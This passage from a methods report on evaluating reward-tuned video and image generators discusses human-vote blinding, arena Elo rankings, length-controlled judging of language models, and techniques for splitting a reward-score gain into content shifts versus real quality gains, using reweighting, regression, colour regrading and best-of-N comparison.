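Multi-view consistency rose from 30.7 for the base model to about 70 with each of the new reward models, but only to 33.4 with VideoReward. Without that dimension, the generator that did best in the human vote falls below the VideoReward generator and scores almost the same as the base model. Leaving out diversity as well puts the VideoReward generator first. The benchmark therefore gives only weak support to the result of the human vote, and chance could explain why the two rankings disagree about first place.

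All three tuned generators scored lower than the base model on two movement dimensions. Mechanics fell from 64.4 to between 52 and 55, and motion rationality from 44.8 to between 38 and 43. These falls are uncertain because each score rests on fewer than 60 videos. But viewers who compared only the tuned generators could not have detected a loss they all shared. The training also compared each generator with a reference copy that was updated every ten steps, which limits how fast the generator can change but not how far it can eventually move from where it started. Votes between each tuned generator and the base model would show whether viewers prefer the tuned videos.

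### Blinding hides the name, not the style

A rater who doesn't know which model made a clip can still see its golden light and attractive faces. In Mannering and colleagues' experiment, participants tended to rank attractive faces higher even when judging fidelity. In *DOLLAR*, human raters also favoured the distilled student after reward tuning had changed the lighting and colour of its videos. If the training judge learned to prefer such looks from human choices, raters in a new comparison may favour them too.

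A vote for golden clips is good evidence that people like them, but it cannot show that the generator now renders people, objects or motion any better. Raters need narrower questions for that, such as which clip has more natural-looking hands. Even then, a pleasing look may influence their answers, as odd movement influenced their judgements of picture quality.

Asking raters separately about preference and prompt match is most useful when the look contradicts the prompt. Given "a harbour on an overcast morning", a rater might prefer a sunny clip but say that the grey one matches the prompt better. The two answers together would reveal the drift. If the prompt doesn't specify the light, no question about a single pair can show whether sunny clips have become too common.

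Short clips probably strengthen the effect of style. Viewers notice strong colour or a beautiful face at once, but may need several viewings to notice that a cup changes shape or that events happen in the wrong order. Evaluators can loop the clips and require raters to watch both to the end before voting. They can also ask some raters to vote again after watching a pair several times. If many of them switch away from the tuned clip, their first vote partly reflected an initial impression.

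### One clip per prompt cannot show narrowing

In most comparisons, raters see one clip from each model per prompt, so they can't tell if the tuned model always shows a harbour from the same angle. Judging many prompts does not solve this, because each prompt has a new subject and the models swap sides at random. A rater may see 20 golden clips in a session without being able to tell that they all came from the same model.

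*Parametric Trajectory Distillation for Few-Step Video Generation* let raters see some of each model's variety. For each prompt, they saw two rows of three clips, one row per model, with the same three seeds in both. The instructions listed diversity alongside picture quality, motion quality and naturalness. Raters gave only one overall preference, so the votes do not show how much diversity counted. A separate question about which row is more varied would show this.

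Three clips per row are enough to reveal severe narrowing. Suppose the base model shows a harbour from four viewpoints equally often, while the tuned model uses one of them 90% of the time. All three clips will share a viewpoint in about 6% of the base model's rows and 73% of the tuned model's. Detecting smaller changes requires longer rows or a direct measure of seed diversity.

To check whether a model gives different subjects the same style, evaluators could show raters a grid of clips from each model, with one clip for each of a dozen prompts. Labelling the grids "A" and "B" would hide the models' names while still letting raters notice that every subject has the same lighting. Raters would need a separate question about variety, because a set of clips can look attractive and still be monotonous.

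### What public arenas measure

Public arenas collect blinded votes on a much larger scale. Visitors see videos from two anonymous models and pick the video they prefer. The arenas convert the votes into Elo-style ratings, where a lead of Δ points corresponds to an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)). A 100-point lead means an expected win rate of about 64%, and a 10-point lead means just over 51%.

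Arena (2026) published a text-to-video ranking on 12 May based on 420,893 votes for 39 models. The leading model had 1,457 points, 22 more than the second and 85 more than the third. But only 15 points separated third place from eighth, which corresponds to a 52% win rate for the third-placed model against the eighth, and Arena estimated that the third-placed model could rank anywhere from third to eighth. A small change in score can therefore move a model several places.

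Rankings also differ between arenas. *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* reports that Grok Imagine 1.0 came first for text-to-video on Artificial Analysis's site but fourth on LM Arena (since renamed Arena). It trailed Google's Veo 3.1 by only nine points on LM Arena, so the two sites' results may differ less than the ranks suggest.

Even on a single site, results can differ between videos with and without sound. In an edition of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* that covers models released up to May 2026, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 tied at 1,211 points. In the separate ranking for video without sound, HappyHorse led by 84 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 62%. Sound seems to have affected people's preferences, although the two rankings may also have had different voters and prompts.

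An Elo rating is relative to the other models in the ranking, so it can change even if the model doesn't. ByteDance's own report, *Seedance 2.0* (2026), gives its model 1,450 points for text-to-video and 1,449 for image-to-video in April, first place in both. By mid-November, Seedance 2.0 had 1,483 points but ranked sixth in the video ranking reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Its successor, Seedance 2.5, had 1,479 points, so voters showed no clear preference for the newer version.

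In the April ranking, people preferred clips from ByteDance's model to those from its competitors. The votes do not show which part of the model's development was responsible, because the competing models differ in size, training data and resolution as well as in post-training. ByteDance's report nevertheless presents the ranking as proof that gains on its own benchmark "translate directly into stronger human preference".

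Developers could measure how tuning affects viewers' preferences by entering the base and tuned models in an arena under separate anonymous names, with the same resolution and sampling settings, and counting the direct votes between them. Even thousands of votes would not show whether the tuned model's output had become less varied, because each visitor would see only one clip from each model.

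## How much of a score gain comes from changed content rather than better video?

Evaluators estimate how much of the judge's score gain comes from changed content by comparing clips from the original and tuned models that have the same content and style. The gain that remains in this comparison is the within-content gain. The rest is the composition effect, which comes from producing more of the clips that the judge favours, such as those with golden light. Human votes can show that people prefer the tuned model's clips, and counts can show that more of those clips have golden light, but neither can show how much the extra golden clips raised the score.

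Evaluators can reweight the clips, fit a regression, edit the colours and rescore, or compare the tuned model with best-of-N selection. Regression adjustment is established on language-model leaderboards, and reweighting is standard in demography and economics. Researchers have also compared tuned image generators with best-of-N. Literature searches found no study that used any of these methods to split a tuned video generator's score gain, so the video examples below use invented numbers.

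### Reweighting the tuned clips

| | Base share | Base score | Tuned share | Tuned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured clips | 20% | 7.0 | 65% | 7.1 |
| Plain clips | 80% | 6.0 | 35% | 6.1 |
| All clips | 100% | 6.20 | 100% | 6.75 |

The average score rises by 0.55 points, although each kind of clip gains only 0.1. If the tuned model had kept the base model's shares, its average would have been

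0.20 × 7.1 + 0.80 × 6.1 = 6.30.

The within-content gain is therefore 6.30 − 6.20 = 0.10 points, and the composition effect is 6.75 − 6.30 = 0.45 points, or about four-fifths of the total. With w for a category's share, m for its average score, and b and t for the base and tuned models, the general formula is

gain = Σ w_b(m_t − m_b) + Σ (w_t − w_b)m_t,

where each sum runs over the categories. The first sum is the within-content gain and the second is the composition effect. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa introduced this decomposition in 1955. Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder brought a regression version to economics in 1973, and Oaxaca used it to study the wage gap between men and women.

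The estimated within-content gain can depend on whether evaluators hold the base model's or the tuned model's content shares fixed. If favoured clips improved from 7.0 to 7.4 and plain clips stayed at 6.0, the total gain would be 0.71 points. The within-content gain would be 0.08 points at the base shares but 0.26 at the tuned shares, because the tuned model makes a larger share of favoured clips. Reporting both figures shows how much the estimate depends on this choice.

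Evaluators should calculate this separately for each prompt, or for groups of similar prompts, and average the results. The base model may make golden clips mostly for sunset prompts, while the tuned model also makes them for overcast prompts, where the judge scores them lower for not matching the prompt. Pooling all the prompts would then make golden clips look as if they had got worse.

### Adjusting for several traits with a regression

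Categories multiply quickly. Ten yes-or-no traits give 1,024 combinations, and saturation has no natural categories at all. A regression handles both problems by estimating how much each trait adds to the score:

score = α_c + δ·T + Σ γ_j z_j + error.

Here α_c is a constant for prompt c, T is 1 for tuned clips and 0 for base clips, and each z_j is a measured trait, such as saturation. The coefficient δ is the within-content gain, and each trait contributes γ_j times its average change.

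Suppose average saturation rises from 0.40 to 0.50. With a coefficient of 3, that contributes 0.30 points to the score gain. If having a person in a clip adds 0.5 points, a rise in the share of such clips from 30% to 46% contributes another 0.08. If the total gain is 0.55 points, these two changes leave 0.17 unexplained. This calculation assumes that a trait adds the same amount to the score in both models' clips. The Oaxaca–Blinder version drops that assumption by fitting separate coefficients for each model.

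Language-model evaluators adopted this kind of adjustment because judges favoured long answers. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, uses a version of GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The baseline itself won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. To correct for this, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, modelled the probability that the judge prefers model m to baseline b as

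P = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ·tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The θ terms represent the models' general strength, Δ is the difference in answer length, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function limits the effect of very large differences, and the last term allows for the difficulty of instruction x. After fitting the model, the researchers set Δ to zero and recalculated the win rates.

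The baseline's range narrowed to 41.9%–51.6%. An older version of GPT-4 that gave short answers rose 20 places, as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Guanaco-13B, an open model, fell 12 places. The correlation with the ranking on Chatbot Arena, which collects human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence is modest (p = 0.07).

Arena's voters also favour long answers. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, August 2024) added answer length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages to the Bradley–Terry model behind the leaderboard. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the adjusted ranking has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025. *What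 Wins a Vote?* (2026) applies the same method to a French arena and corrects for testing many features at once.

### Weaknesses of the language-model corrections

Adjusted scores can still be manipulated. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the requested answer length.

Dubois and colleagues also found a way to inflate their own regression's estimate. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except good answers about as long as the baseline's. The raw win rate was only 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to length and estimated a win rate of 25.9%. Penalising large length coefficients reduced this to 12.2%. A video generator could cause the same error unintentionally. If its broken clips also had dull colours, a regression might attribute their low scores to the colours.

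A more basic problem is that these adjustments rely on observed differences rather than controlled changes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. Adjusting for length then removes some of the benefit of the reasoning. The list of features may also be incomplete. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emojis and emotional tone.

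### A regression on image scores

The nearest example for images comes from Mannering and colleagues, who used 40 labelled attributes to predict HPSv3's scores for real photographs of faces. They used LASSO, a regression that drops weak predictors first as its penalty increases. Attractiveness stayed in the model until the penalty reached 0.63, while the next two attributes, wearing a hat and having an oval face, dropped out at 0.25.

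The linear correction for attractiveness described earlier would not separate the effect of changed content from that of better video if it were applied separately to the base and tuned models. It keeps the corrected scores as close as possible to the originals, so each model's average hardly changes. A before-and-after comparison needs the same correction applied to both models.

Such a comparison would suit another of their experiments, in which they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 against HPSv2.1 and a face generator against PickScore. The average predicted attractiveness of the faces tended to rise over three rounds of training. Multiplying that rise by a coefficient for attractiveness would estimate how much of the score gain came from attractiveness.

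### What the split can get wrong

The composition effect can be a real improvement, for example if the favoured clips are the ones without deformed hands. Under the ideal tuning formula, it would account for the whole gain if the categories were fine enough. The split separates changes in the listed traits from everything else, and evaluators have to decide which traits to list.

The clearest examples of content traits are those that the prompt leaves open and that do not make a clip better or worse, such as the time of day. Deformed hands are a quality problem and should not be counted as content. Sharpness and amount of movement are harder to classify, because either can be a fault or a matter of style. Evaluators can report the split between content and quality with and without these two traits.

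Leaving out a trait causes the opposite error. If tuning makes faces more attractive and nobody measures attractiveness, the resulting score gain will count as within-content gain. A large within-content gain therefore needs support from held-out judges or human votes before anyone treats it as evidence of better video.

Labelling errors can have the same effect. Suppose a labeller misclassifies 10% of favoured clips as plain and 10% of plain clips as favoured. In the first example, the measured within-content gain would rise from 0.10 to 0.27 points, and the composition effect would fall from 0.45 to 0.28. Each labelled category is now a mixture, and the tuned model's mixtures contain more favoured clips, so both categories seem to have improved. If human checks have established the error rates, evaluators can correct the shares with

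true share = (measured share − f)/(h − f),

where h is the chance that the labeller recognises a favoured clip and f is the chance that it mislabels a plain one. The category averages need a similar correction.

Rare categories make the estimate unstable. If only 8 of 400 tuned clips are plain, compared with 80% of the base clips, those 8 clips carry 80% of the weight in the reweighted average. The estimate is then about as precise as one from 12 equally weighted clips. If the tuned model makes no plain clips, there is no data on whether its plain clips would have improved. A regression will still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating from other clips.

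Dubois and colleagues saw this instability when they calculated win rates separately for answers longer and shorter than the baseline's, then averaged the two. The truncation trick raised this average by 40.8 percentage points, and raised the win rate from the penalised regression by 8.5.

### Changing the colours and rescoring

Evaluators can test whether the judge rewards the new colours themselves by recolouring finished clips, as in the single-property audits of judges. Here the edit reproduces the colour change that tuning caused, so they can compare its effect on the score with the actual gain.

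The first test gives base clips the tuned model's colour grade. Evaluators convert the frames to a colour space that separates lightness from colour, such as Lab, and measure the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel in both models' clips. They then change each pixel value x to

x′ = m + (μ_t − μ_b) + (σ_t/σ_b)(x − m),

where m is the mean of that channel over the whole clip. This is a version of Reinhard colour transfer. Using one adjustment for all the frames avoids adding flicker, and using the models' average difference preserves each clip's own character. The second test reverses the adjustment to give tuned clips the base model's colours.

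If tuning also added objects, such as wheat fields, their colours would affect the averages. Evaluators can reduce this problem by estimating the adjustment from pairs of clips with the same labelled content.

Suppose the base clips score 6.20 and rise to 6.50 with the tuned colour grade, while the tuned clips score 6.75 and fall to 6.40 with the base grade. Colour then accounts for 0.30 points of the gain by the first test and 0.35 by the second. Editing can lower the score, so evaluators need a control, such as applying the adjustment and then undoing it. If the control lowers the score by 0.05 points, the corrected estimates are 0.35 and 0.30. Either way, colour accounts for more than half of the 0.55-point gain. A larger gap between the two estimates would suggest that the grade's effect depends on what the clip shows.

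The choice of colour transfer method can affect the judge's score. In sample pictures from *Neural Artistic Style and Color Transfer Using Deep Learning* (2025), Reinhard's method and histogram matching reproduced the intended colours and saturation, while a method based on principal components faded the colours and lost detail. A judge could give a lower score for the lost detail, which would hide its preference for the colours. Colour transfer also doesn't reproduce the long shadows of a low sun, so these tests measure only the effect of the colour grade, not of golden-hour lighting as a whole.

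Some image studies contain parts of this test. *PromptLNet* (2025) adjusts saturation in dark pictures and scores the result with a reward model, but it does so to enhance the pictures rather than for diagnosis. *MR-IQA-2* (2026) plots scores before and after edits against luminance, contrast and saturation, but its edits can change several properties at once. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) measures brightness, saturation, contrast, colourfulness and whiteness in image generators tuned against ImageReward, because reward hacking can push these properties to extremes. These five measures would be a sensible starting point for either a regression or a regrading test.

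Developers can also try to make the judge insensitive to colour. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about 5 million pairs of images from Arena votes, with random changes to brightness, contrast and saturation. A regrading test would show how much sensitivity remained.

### Comparing with best-of-N at the same score

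Best-of-N selection leaves the generator unchanged, so it shows how the judge's preferences alone would change the output. For each prompt, the training judge picks the best of N clips from the base model, and evaluators increase N until the picks' average score matches the tuned model's. They then compare the two sets of clips using counts, held-out judges and human votes.

Selecting clips by score also shifts their content. In the earlier example, choosing the best of five clips raised the share with golden light from 20% to 67%. If the tuned model produces far more golden clips than selection does at the same score, training has caused more drift than was needed to reach that score. If people prefer the tuned clips to the selected ones, training has provided a benefit that selection did not.

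This comparison is practical only for moderate gains. If the base clips' scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 clips averages about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. Matching a gain of 2.2 standard deviations takes about 45 clips per prompt, and matching a gain of 4 takes about 20,000. If the final model's score is too high to match, evaluators can use an earlier checkpoint.

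*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) made a similar comparison for images, using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and a version tuned with Flow-GRPO against the GenEval reward, which also checks counts, colours and positions. For each of 398 new prompts, a VLM picked the best of 16 base images. N was fixed at 16 in advance rather than matched to the training reward, but the two sets happened to have almost the same average PickScore, 23.32 for the picks and 23.31 for the tuned model. A random base image averaged 23.06.

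Despite the tie, people judged that more of the tuned images matched their prompts (75.9%, against 70.4% of the picks). All of the tuned model's lead came from prompts that specified a position, such as one object to the left of another, where it was 37 percentage points ahead. On the other prompts, the picks were about 2 points ahead, which could be due to chance. Bhatnagar also reweighted the results to match the mix of prompt types in GenEval. This is the Kitagawa calculation applied to prompts instead of content, and it changed the gap measured by automatic judges only from 9.3 to 9.2 points.

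Tuning seems to have done more than multiply the odds of a correct image by the same factor for every prompt. The estimated factor of about six would have given an accuracy of 61.5%, but the automatic judges measured 68.0%. The estimation method explains only about 1.7 points of this 6.5-point gap. The tuned model also solved 20 prompts that the base model had failed in 128 attempts. With 1,024 attempts, the base model solved half of those 20.

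The tuned model's images were less varied, however. Sets of 32 images for the same prompt had an average Vendi score of 3.08, compared with 4.28 for the base model. The base images were ordinary samples, so these figures do not show how much variety best-of-16 selection would preserve. The tuned model's images were also less varied among correct images alone (2.19 against 2.61 for sets of eight). The tuning run therefore improved layout but reduced variety, and PickScore did not reflect either change.

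*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports that tuned image generators match or exceed best-of-N on GenEval, but it compares the two methods only on the reward. GenEval does not score how attractive an image looks, so a generator tuned against a VLM judge could compare less well with best-of-N.

The result of such a comparison can depend on the judge. When people judged the images, the tuned model led the picks by 5.5 points. On the same images, it led by 10.8 points according to a detector similar to the training reward, but trailed by 0.5 points according to a VLM similar to the picker. The detector accepted 89.7% of the correct tuned images but only 78.9% of the correct picks. The VLM accepted 34.7% of the incorrect picks but only 18.8% of the incorrect tuned images, probably because the picker had already selected images whose errors VLMs tend to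 miss. Bhatnagar therefore recommends checking the selected images by hand.
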